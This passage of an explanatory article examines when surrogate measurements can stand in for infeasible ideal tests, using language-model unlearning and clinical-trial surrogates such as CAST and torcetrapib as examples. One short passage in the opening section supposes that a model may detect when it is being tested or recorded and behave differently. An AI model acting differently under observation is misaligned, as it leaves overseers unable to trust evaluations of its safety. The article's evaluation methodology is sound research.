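# Surrogate evaluations in AI safety: when a stand-in for an infeasible ideal test can be trusted

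## Ideal references and the measurements that replace them

A surrogate evaluation replaces a better test that nobody can run. For example, a trial of a blood-pressure drug can measure blood pressure within months, although doctors and patients care about strokes over many years. AI evaluators often face the same constraint. When they cannot make the observation that would settle whether a model is safe in some respect, they measure something else and reason from that.

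Suppose a developer trains a language model and then finds that some of the training documents, perhaps private medical records, should not have been included. The developer runs a procedure meant to remove those documents' influence from the model, and then needs to know whether the procedure worked.

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of words, until the predictions fit the training text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for example to make it follow instructions. Training doesn't store each document in a separate place that somebody could later empty, so deleting the file from the dataset afterwards does nothing to the model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo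 (2026) point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that the information stays in the parameters, and that an attacker who can only query the model can often recover it.

A developer could settle whether the documents still influence the altered model by training a new model from random parameters, using the same procedure without those documents, and comparing the two. If they behave alike, the influence is gone. But a developer who could retrain would hardly need this check, because they would already have the model that the removal procedure was meant to imitate.

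### Vocabulary and notation

The comparison with a retrained model is an ideal reference, meaning a comparison or outcome that would settle the safety question if anyone could obtain it. A surrogate is whatever the evaluator measures instead, such as the model's score on a quiz about the deleted documents. The target outcome is what the evaluator cares about and hopes to predict from the surrogate, here the influence the documents still have on the model. The intervention is the change being evaluated, such as a drug, a training step, a data deletion or a product update.

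Most of these terms come from clinical trials. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint as one that trials use instead of directly measuring whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. Researchers expect the surrogate to predict that benefit, based on other evidence. Medical statisticians often write Z for the intervention, S for the surrogate and T for the target outcome, but other fields use different letters, and T sometimes stands for the treatment.

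| | Drug trial | Removal of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention (Z) | giving patients a statin | running the removal procedure |
| Surrogate (S) | LDL cholesterol | score on a quiz about the documents |
| Target outcome (T) | heart attacks and strokes | influence the documents still have |
| Ideal reference | a long randomised trial that counts heart attacks and strokes | models retrained without the documents |

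An intervention class is a set of changes similar enough that evidence from some applies to the next. A surrogate that is sound for one class can be useless for another. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, a paper on whether the thickness of an artery wall can stand in for heart disease in statin trials, warns that a marker may qualify for one intervention and fail for others. According to a definition in CISMeF's *Surrogate Endpoint*, an entry in a catalogue of medical terms, anyone who uses a surrogate should name the outcome it replaces, the class of therapy, and the patients and stage of disease.

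Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the idea to AI products and examines when a company may release a change on the strength of an offline test, without a live experiment on users. Schultzberg argues that the risk of a wrong decision depends on the test, the outcome and the class of changes together, and so is "not an intrinsic property of the eval". This is because the risk can be learned only from earlier changes where someone measured the effects on both S and T (statisticians call the relationship between these effects trial-level surrogacy). The past changes and the new one must be draws from the same population of changes, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. For example, one team might remove documents by running training in reverse, so that the model becomes less likely to produce them, while another might teach the model to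 decline any question about them. Both methods lower the quiz score, but a record of success with the first gives little reason to believe the score when it comes from the second.

### Why the ideal is out of reach

The most obvious reason an ideal test can be infeasible is cost, and retraining a model is a clear example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model of 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at two dollars per chip-hour. About 47 of those days went to the base model, whose main training stage used 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and about nine went to the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. How much it costs to retrain a model without unwanted documents therefore depends on when they entered training. The developer can keep the base model and repeat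 only the last few days if the documents entered during fine-tuning, but has to repeat everything if they entered at the start.

Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. A developer that has paid for one training run could in principle pay for a second, but no developer could pay for a new run for every deletion request. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the difficulty when it describes retraining as computationally intractable for large language models.

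Other ideal tests are ruled out because they would be dangerous or unethical. In medicine, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) gives the example of established drug classes such as blood-pressure medicines. A trial that compared strokes between a new drug and a placebo would leave some patients without a treatment that works, so trials of new drugs in these classes measure the surrogate, blood pressure. Similarly, an AI evaluator cannot let a criminal attack a hospital's computers to find out whether a model would help. The evaluator instead sets an exercise or asks questions about the relevant skills.

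Some outcomes are impossible to observe. For example, an evaluator may want to know how a model would act if it could not detect that it was being tested. But the evaluator learns about the model by testing it, and a test can contain cues that reveal that it is a test. Records from real use come closer to the ideal, but they arrive after release, too late to inform the decision that the test was meant to support. A model may also be able to detect that its actions are being recorded.

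How far researchers can check a surrogate depends on which of these obstacles rules out the ideal test. If the ideal test is too expensive, they can run a small version of it, such as retraining a small model or repeating a short stage of training, and see whether the surrogate's result would have been correct. A small version of a real attack is harder to arrange, and researchers may learn little from it about a large one. If the behaviour being tested changes under observation, there may be no smaller version of the ideal test to run.

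### Unlearning as closeness between two distributions

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it resembles the retrained model, without retraining. But there is no single retrained model, because training is partly random. The starting parameters and the order in which the procedure reads the data vary from run to run, so two retrainings on identical documents give slightly different models. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the definition therefore compares the distribution of models that unlearning produces over many runs with the distribution that retraining produces.

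Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the data to remove) and R the retain set (everything else in D). Write Θ′ for a random model from the unlearning procedure and Θ_R for a random model trained from scratch on R. Unlearning is exact if Θ′ and Θ_R have the same distribution. It is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set A of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in A] + \delta$$

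$$\Pr[\Theta_R \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta' \in A] + \delta$$

The form comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. The set A can be anything an observer might test for. Suppose it contains all models that complete a certain private sentence from the forget set, and that one retrained model in a hundred does so by luck. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, at most about 1.1 unlearned models in a hundred may complete the sentence. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, which puts the limit above 100 per cent, so every unlearned model could leak the sentence without violating the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore useful only when ε is small. The case ε = δ = 0 is called exact unlearning. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, states that the only known way to achieve it for neural networks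 is to retrain the model or the affected parts of it.

The definition makes the ideal reference more expensive than it first appeared. A single retrained model is one draw from a distribution, and an evaluator cannot estimate the spread from one draw. Retraining fifty copies of Olmo 3 would cost nearly $140 million at the price above.

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical proof that they meet the definition for a stated ε, but most do not. The reference procedure in the proof may differ from the developer's own training recipe, as long as it uses only the retain set. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that can show a claimed ε to be too small. The auditor picks a random half of some candidate batches of data, trains a model on that half and the retain set, unlearns the chosen half, and then tries to guess from the resulting model which batches were in it. After perfect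 unlearning, the guesses would be no better than chance. For methods with proofs, the audit established only very small lower bounds on ε, which is consistent with their proofs. For common methods without proofs, including reversed training on the forget set and fine-tuning on the retain set, ε often had to exceed 50, and a factor of e⁵⁰ is effectively no guarantee. The experiments used a standard image collection and Shakespeare's text, and covered only the strict case δ = 0. The audit also repeats the whole cycle of training and unlearning many times, so, like the ideal test, it requires a great deal of computation.

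A second difficulty comes from training in stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, placing one of them, a set of polite refusals, first, second, third or fourth in the sequence. They then unlearned the refusals in the same way each time. The other three datasets kept their order, so all four versions of a model share one retrained reference. The unlearned versions nevertheless diverged within a few steps, so they cannot all match that reference. On two of the larger models, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between versions. Yu and colleagues conclude that retraining is an ill-posed target for methods that use only the forget set and no information about the model's training history. Their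 argument doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set. It gives reason to doubt that a low-compute method that comes close to the reference on one model will do so on the next, but it doesn't challenge the reference itself.

### Goals that a dataset defines, and goals that a policy defines

A model can match the reference and still answer some questions about the documents it was meant to forget, because a model retrained without those documents can learn enough from similar ones. In an example from Triantafillou and colleagues, removing a rare star from the training data leaves the retrained model unable to recognise that star, but after two of many circles are removed, it still recognises circles. Faithful unlearning would therefore preserve the ability to recognise circles.

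This is the right result for a deletion request, but it may be the wrong one for a safety request. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose reserving the word "unlearning" for goals defined by a dataset, where the model should match one that never saw a given forget set. "Forget harmful knowledge" is a goal defined by a policy, so someone has to choose the boundary between what the model should and should not do. Retraining cannot determine whether the model should lose only step-by-step instructions for a bomb or the underlying chemistry too, or whether forgetting Stephen King includes forgetting his life, his novels and discussion of the film versions.

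The two kinds of goal can conflict. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trained its model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and must now make its model unlearn them. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would lack that improvement, so faithful unlearning must remove it too. A model that declines the original questions but keeps its new skill has failed, however well it does on a quiz. Under a policy goal, even a perfectly retrained model can fail, because it may still supply a dangerous fact that also appears in documents nobody removed.

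Triantafillou and colleagues draw the contrast less sharply. They call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole behaviour that the examples represent. In their scheme, the reference for removing a behaviour is a model retrained without any training example of it. They add that in practice one may be unable to find every such example, and that some abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, come from so many examples that no natural subset exists. This seems right but incomplete. Once a team has listed every document that counts as weapons material, it can use a model retrained without those documents as its reference. But a second team would list different documents and get a different reference, and matching either one would not show that the model is harmless. The ideal reference for harmlessness is what people could do with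 the model in the world, which is infeasible to test because it is dangerous, rather than because it is expensive, as retraining is.

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should not quietly replace a goal with an easier one because the original is infeasible to test. This is their reply to the objection that a definition nobody can feasibly test is of little use. They accept substitutes for the reference if researchers say what each one approximates. The substitutes are a rerun of only the fine-tuning stage, a retraining study on a smaller model, or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the documents. Each of these is itself a surrogate and needs the same scrutiny as a quiz score.

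Five questions apply to every such measurement, whatever the safety problem behind it:

1. What is the ideal reference, and what keeps it out of reach?
2. What does the evaluator measure in its place?
3. Which interventions does the surrogate judge, and are they alike enough to form a class?
4. How did anyone check the surrogate? For the quiz score, a good check would set it beside a few small models that somebody had retrained in full.
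5. How did failure show? A model might fail every question about the deleted documents, for example, and then recover them after a few minutes of further training.

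## Clinical surrogates that misled doctors, and some that did not

The surest way to check a surrogate is to obtain the ideal reference anyway and compare the two. Medical researchers have done this many times, running trials large and long enough to count deaths or heart attacks after doctors had come to rely on a surrogate. Some of these trials supported the surrogate. In others, a drug improved the surrogate, but patients who took it died at a higher rate than those who did not.

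### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

A heart attack leaves scarred muscle, and a scarred heart often produces early extra beats in its lower chambers. Many patients feel little or nothing. Doctors worried about these beats because they predicted death, and because a dangerous rhythm in the same chambers can kill suddenly. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, cite earlier research in which patients with more than ten extra beats an hour had a fourfold higher mortality. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the beats, although previous studies had not shown that the drugs reduced sudden death in the long run.

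The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to answer the question. The surrogate was the number of extra beats, counted with a Holter monitor, a portable recorder worn for about a day, and the target outcome was death. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a record kept by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a pilot study of 500 patients first compared four drugs with a placebo, and the full trial began enrolling in 1987. Patients needed at least six extra beats an hour and a weakened heart. The trial excluded anyone whose irregular rhythm caused severe symptoms, because giving such a patient a placebo would have been hard to justify.

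Before randomisation, doctors gave every patient the drugs openly to find one that worked. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90 per cent could be randomised. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989. One of three drugs had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75 per cent), and the investigators had randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or switch to a placebo.

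This design was a favorable test of the surrogate, because each patient in the drug group had already shown a large improvement on it. If suppressing the beats prevented deaths, the placebo group should have done worse.

Instead, after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

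| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The two groups had similar rates of non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and second heart attacks, so doctors had few warning signs. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would have seen about one extra death in ten months. Because these patients had recently survived a heart attack and were already at risk, nobody could have recognized that death as extra without a placebo group. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, and stopped early again because deaths rose on that drug too.

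### Better cholesterol readings and more deaths

People with more blood cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles have more heart disease, and people with more in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles have less. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) recounts how researchers found that some people in Japan had extremely high HDL cholesterol because they lacked CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. A drug that blocked CETP might therefore protect the heart. Torcetrapib, the leading candidate, raised HDL cholesterol and lowered LDL cholesterol.

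Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 patients either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1 per cent and their LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9 per cent. But their risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25 per cent higher than on atorvastatin alone, and their risk of death was 58 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 119 per cent). The absolute difference in deaths was small, with 1.2 per cent of the torcetrapib group dying compared with 0.8 per cent of the other group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). The investigators had planned to follow patients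 for an average of four and a half years but stopped the trial after a median of 550 days. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a marker but worsens the outcome that the marker was meant to predict.

Researchers disagree about what caused the deaths. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Rader argues that these effects are specific to torcetrapib, because other drugs that block CETP do not raise blood pressure. He argues that they probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths, but he finds the other deaths harder to explain. Among patients on torcetrapib, 24 died of cancer and nine of infections, compared with 14 and none in the comparison group.

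*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a 2014 review, disputes that a side effect explains torcetrapib's harm. If the changes in HDL and LDL had brought the expected benefits, a side effect would have had to raise mortality by about 125 per cent to cancel them and still leave the observed harm, which the review considers highly unlikely. However, 75 percentage points of that figure come from the benefit expected from HDL. If raising HDL does not protect the heart at all, a much smaller side effect could explain the harm. The review also notes that dalcetrapib, a related drug that did not affect blood pressure, failed to reduce cardiovascular deaths, which also suggests that raising HDL does not protect the heart. Most plausibly, HDL was a poor surrogate and torcetrapib was also a harmful molecule.

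### Slower tumour growth without longer life

Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. Researchers can measure it sooner than overall survival. In BOLERO-2, a trial in one type of advanced breast cancer, the drug everolimus lengthened progression-free survival by 6.5 months, but the trial did not show that patients lived longer, as *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* reports. This is weaker evidence against the surrogate than CAST provided, because a trial large enough to detect slower tumour growth can be too small to detect a modest gain in survival.

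One possible explanation for the gap is statistical. When a patient leaves a trial before the tumour has grown, statisticians usually count the time up to that day and then drop the patient from the calculation, which they call censoring. If side effects drive the frailest patients, or those with the most aggressive tumours, out of the drug group, the remaining patients will do better than the whole group would have done, and the drug will seem to slow the disease more than it does. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* suggests that this may have happened in BOLERO-2. Death is much harder to mismeasure, because investigators can usually find out whether a patient is alive even after treatment stops.

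### Why a good predictor can be a bad surrogate

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets published a set of causal explanations for such failures. Fleming repeated them, under the motto "a correlate does not a surrogate make", in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

The simplest explanation for a misleading surrogate is that it isn't part of how the disease causes harm. Pregnant women with HIV who have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. Fleming said that interleukin-2, a drug that raises the CD4 count, has no effect on transmission when given late in pregnancy, because the count isn't part of how the virus reaches the child. Doctors can still use the count to identify mothers at high risk, but not to judge whether a treatment has lowered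 that risk.

A surrogate can also mislead when a disease causes harm by several pathways and the surrogate covers only one. Some hospital patients carry antibiotic-resistant bacteria in the gut that can invade the blood. Researchers considered judging a treatment by whether it cleared these bacteria from the gut, because a trial that counted bloodstream infections would need more than 1,000 patients. But the same bacteria also live on the skin, so a patient whose gut was clear could still get a bloodstream infection.

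A surrogate can also make an effective treatment look ineffective, if the treatment works by a pathway that the surrogate does not measure. In a trial of gamma-interferon for children with an inherited immune disorder, the investigators had thought of measuring how well the children's cells killed bacteria, but decided to count serious infections as well. Infections fell by 70 per cent, while the measure of bacterial killing did not change. If the investigators had relied on the surrogate alone, they would have rejected the treatment.

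The last explanation is that a drug has a side effect that affects the outcome without acting through the surrogate. Fleming placed the CAST drugs and torcetrapib in this category. The CAST drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but they also had another effect on the heart, which even an accurate count of extra beats could not have revealed. That effect killed more patients than the suppression could have saved.

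Comparing patients within a trial doesn't reliably expose these problems. Fleming described a trial of epoetin, which treats anaemia, in people with kidney failure. Within each dose group, a rise of ten points in hematocrit (the percentage of blood volume that consists of red cells) was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly ten points more than the standard dose, so deaths should have fallen by at least a quarter, but they rose by 30 per cent. A likely reason is that healthier patients respond better to the drug and also live longer, so hematocrit and survival would rise together even if raising hematocrit helped nobody. Similarly, patients whose HDL rose most on torcetrapib had fewer major cardiovascular events, which Rader called tantalising, yet the torcetrapib group as a whole did worse.

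### Surrogates that have held up

Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate that worked. Lowering it does not make a patient feel better, but Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, cites large trials in which doing so reduced heart attacks and strokes. Fleming agreed that blood pressure was one of the rare validated surrogates, because many trials had tested it across several classes of drug and the size of the fall in pressure had accurately predicted the size of the benefit. But he warned that very large reductions are not always better.

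For HIV, the surrogate is viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Fleming thought that if a drug kept the virus undetectable for a year in patients with very low CD4 counts, it would probably prevent AIDS-related illness and death. He was less sure about newly infected patients, who might not fall ill for many years. The surrogate would be most useful for these patients, because a trial that waited for illness would take so long.

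Early colon cancer shows the same trade-off and fits Fleming's remark that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least." An analysis of 18 randomised trials found that the more a treatment delayed or reduced recurrence after surgery, the more it improved survival. But death follows soon after recurrence in this disease, so measuring recurrence instead saves only a modest amount of time.

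Cholesterol has a mixed record as a surrogate. Fleming cited an analysis of 50 trials of early treatments, such as diet and older drugs, that lowered LDL by about 10 per cent. Deaths from heart disease fell, but deaths from other causes rose, and overall survival did not change. Statins then lowered LDL by about 30 per cent, and patients lived longer. LDL reduction had become a good surrogate for statins, but not for torcetrapib, which also lowered LDL.

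Evidence from one class of drugs can fail to carry over to another because trials measure all of a drug's effects together. The fall in LDL predicts the benefit of a new statin partly because the drug's other effects are likely to resemble those of earlier statins. A drug with a different mechanism has different side effects, and may lack some benefits that statins have apart from lowering LDL. Blood pressure has stronger support because drugs that lower it in different ways have produced similar benefits, and some other shared effect is unlikely to explain them all. But evidence from varied drugs isn't a guarantee. Fleming noted that the evidence for cholesterol had also seemed to come from a wide range of treatments until torcetrapib.

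Two results from November 2026 show that whether a surrogate can be trusted depends on the particular marker. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is another particle that carries cholesterol, and genetic studies had long suggested that it causes heart disease. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first trial to test whether a drug aimed at Lp(a) prevents cardiovascular events, with 8,323 patients. The drug, pelacarsen, lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78 per cent but made no difference to the time before a heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure or cardiovascular death, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). Genetic evidence is better than a plain correlation because people inherit their genes before any disease begins. But it compares lifelong differences in Lp(a), whereas the trial tested lowering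 Lp(a) for a few years in people who already had heart disease.

The other result supported LDL as a surrogate. 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reports that inclisiran, which lowers LDL by stopping the liver from making a protein called PCSK9, reduced cardiovascular events when added to standard treatment. Steinzor's *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved enlicitide, a pill that blocks the same protein, in July 2026 based on LDL reductions of 55.8 and 59 per cent in two trials. The inclisiran result gives more reason to trust LDL for enlicitide than the statin trials do, because inclisiran and enlicitide both act on PCSK9. But enlicitide could still have a harmful side effect of its own, as torcetrapib did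 when it raised blood pressure.

### Faster approval and weaker evidence

The enlicitide trials also show why developers want surrogates. One needed only 303 patients, and the other measured LDL after 24 weeks, whereas the Lp(a) trial took seven years. Patients with a serious illness may not be able to wait that long, and a company that can test drugs cheaply can afford to test more of them. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favours wider use of good surrogates, cites an estimate that each year cut from the time to market increases research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. It also argues that long trials discourage investment in treatments for slow diseases. Investors in cancer research have favoured types that kill quickly, because trials of treatments for them finish sooner.

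Even when a surrogate is not misleading, a small trial can miss serious harms. If the torcetrapib trial had enrolled 300 patients, a rise in deaths from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent would have meant less than one extra death. Trials with a surrogate as their main outcome also tend to overestimate health benefits, by more than 40 per cent according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*.

The FDA sorts surrogates into two grades. A validated surrogate has been shown to predict patient benefit reliably and can support ordinary approval. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, which the agency created for serious diseases in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial does not confirm it.

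Later trials do not always confirm that a drug approved on a surrogate helps patients. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it lengthened progression-free survival, but the approval ended after later trials found no effect on how long patients lived. The Institute for Progress notes that the same surrogate predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer, so its validity depends on the disease as well as the drug. Confirmation can also be slow. *Confirming Hope*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, gives the example of eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA approved it in 2016 because it slightly increased a muscle protein, and later approved three similar drugs on the same basis. When the memo appeared, no completed study had confirmed that eteplirsen helped patients. The Institute for Progress also reports that cancer drugs usually stay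 on the market even when later trials fail to show longer survival.

In 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, despite evidence against the surrogate. The surrogate was the clearing of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline, and the agency's own statisticians had found no association between the change in amyloid and patients' outcomes. The FDA's advisory committee had recommended against approval, and three of its members resigned after the decision. The manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

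The evidence for a surrogate graded as validated can be weaker than the label suggests. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that have supported or could support approvals, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that it omits the strength of the evidence for each. In a review of 15 FDA studies conducted to validate surrogates for cancer drugs, only one study found a strong correlation with overall survival. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates from trials in other chronic diseases. For 22 of them, nobody had published an analysis across trials comparing effects on the surrogate with effects on patients. Of the other 15, three showed consistently strong associations.

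The FDA now runs a stricter programme, which requires evidence from many randomised trials before it qualifies a surrogate for general use. In December 2025, the FDA qualified bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. The effort took 12 years, even though researchers had measured bone density in trials for decades and needed no new trials.

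## The conditions for a valid surrogate

In 1989, the year of the arrhythmia trial's preliminary report, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. In papers that appeared alongside his, other statisticians accepted a measurement if it was closely enough correlated with the target outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more. Under his definition, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the target outcome. In the notation introduced earlier, with Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the target outcome:

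$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

Here f(S | Z) is the distribution of the surrogate among patients who receive treatment Z, and f(S) is its distribution among all patients. If the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged, it must also leave the target outcome unchanged, and vice versa. The definition covers only whether an effect exists. Prentice also considered requiring the surrogate to predict the size of the effect, but thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply.

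The definition also ties each surrogate to particular treatments. For example, records of how much people smoke could serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of classes that help smokers quit, but they would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who keep smoking.

### Prentice's four criteria

Prentice turned the definition into conditions that researchers could examine in trial data. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set them out as four criteria:

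1. The treatment affects the target outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the target outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the target outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last criterion is unit-level surrogacy, and most of the later debate is about it. It matters because the distribution of the target outcome under a treatment is an average over the possible surrogate values:

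$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS$$

Unit-level surrogacy removes Z from the first factor, so the treatment can change T only by changing S. If S and T can each be only good or bad, the effect on T is the treatment's effect on S multiplied by the difference in T between good and bad S. For example, if good outcomes are 40 percentage points more common among patients with a good surrogate, and the treatment gives 20 more patients per hundred a good surrogate, it must produce 0.4 × 20 = 8 more good outcomes per hundred patients.

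Prentice used breast-cancer screening to show how demanding this is. The surrogate was a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer, and the target outcome was death from breast cancer. Unit-level surrogacy requires the "advanced" category to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from the disease. The category must also be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women inside it face the same risk, even though screening may find their cancers at different stages. A definition that meets one requirement can easily fail the other.

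When a surrogate has more than two values, even perfect unit-level surrogacy does not guarantee that it meets Prentice's definition. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with 500 patients in each group and three surrogate categories, in which 20, 50 and 80 per cent of patients have the outcome. The treatment shrinks the middle category from 300 patients to 100 and adds 100 to each of the others. Patients with the same surrogate value have the same outcome rate in both groups, and the treatment clearly changes the surrogate. Yet 280 patients in each group have the outcome, because the two shifts cancel. Prentice assumed that such exact cancellation does not occur, and he thought this assumption would usually be harmless.

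### Why one trial cannot establish unit-level surrogacy

Buyse and Molenberghs tried the criteria on a trial of interferon-alpha for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys eyesight. They asked whether the loss of two lines on an eye chart by six months could stand in for the loss of three lines by one year. The 190 patients were on either a placebo or the highest dose of the drug.

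The drug roughly doubled the odds of losing sight by both measures, with odds ratios of 2.01 at six months and 1.93 at one year. Patients who lost two lines by six months had about 19 times the odds of losing three lines by one year. All three relationships were statistically significant. After adjustment for sight at six months, the drug's odds ratio for sight loss at one year fell to 1.44 and was no longer significant (p = 0.34). On the usual reading of such tests, the surrogate met all four criteria.

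However, a non-significant result is not evidence that an effect is zero. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 3 for the adjusted odds ratio, so the drug might have tripled the odds of losing three lines through an effect that the six-month measurement missed. Buyse and Molenberghs conclude that the test can reject a poor surrogate but cannot validate a good one. A surrogate is also more likely to pass the test in a smaller trial, because a smaller trial is less likely to detect an effect that bypasses the surrogate.

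A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not solve another problem. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable overall, but it does not make patients with the same surrogate value comparable between the groups, because the treatment has already influenced who has that value. If a drug damages eyesight, the patients who still see well after six months on it may be unusually resilient, and comparing them with placebo patients who see equally well would make the drug look safer than it is. The adjusted effect therefore mixes the drug's effect with differences between the patients.

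### The proportion of the effect explained

Since nobody can prove that an adjusted effect is exactly zero, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed in 1992 that researchers estimate how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. They defined the proportion explained as

$$PE = \frac{\beta - \beta_S}{\beta}$$

where β is the effect of the treatment on the target outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate. If nothing remains, PE is 1. If adjustment changes nothing, PE is 0. In the eyesight trial, β was 0.66 and β_S was 0.36 (both are logarithms of odds ratios), so PE was 0.45.

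Despite its name, PE isn't a true proportion. Suppose S and T are continuous measurements, both in units of their own standard deviations. Buyse and Molenberghs show that the adjusted effect is then β_S = β − ρα, where α is the effect of the treatment on the surrogate and ρ is the correlation between S and T within the treatment groups. This gives

$$PE = \rho\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The correlation cannot exceed 1, but α/β can have any size and either sign. For example, if ρ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the adjusted effect is −0.15 and the surrogate "explains" 150 per cent of the effect. This happens when a treatment also causes harm that does not act through the surrogate and cancels part of the benefit. If a larger harm lowers β to −0.1, PE is −4.5.

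Such values occur in practice. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) lists a PE of 1.34 for progression-free survival in advanced ovarian cancer, and one of −0.94 in a schizophrenia trial where one rating scale was the surrogate for another.

PE is also very imprecise. Its confidence interval in the eyesight trial ran from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, it would have run from 0.22 to 0.75. PE is imprecise because its denominator is the effect on the target outcome, and researchers want a surrogate mainly when that effect is hard to measure.

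### A better surrogate and worse outcomes

The surrogate paradox can arise from quite ordinary numbers. Suppose a treatment raises the share of patients with a good surrogate from 40 to 60 per cent, and outcomes are as follows:

| | Controls | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good surrogate | 40% | 60% |
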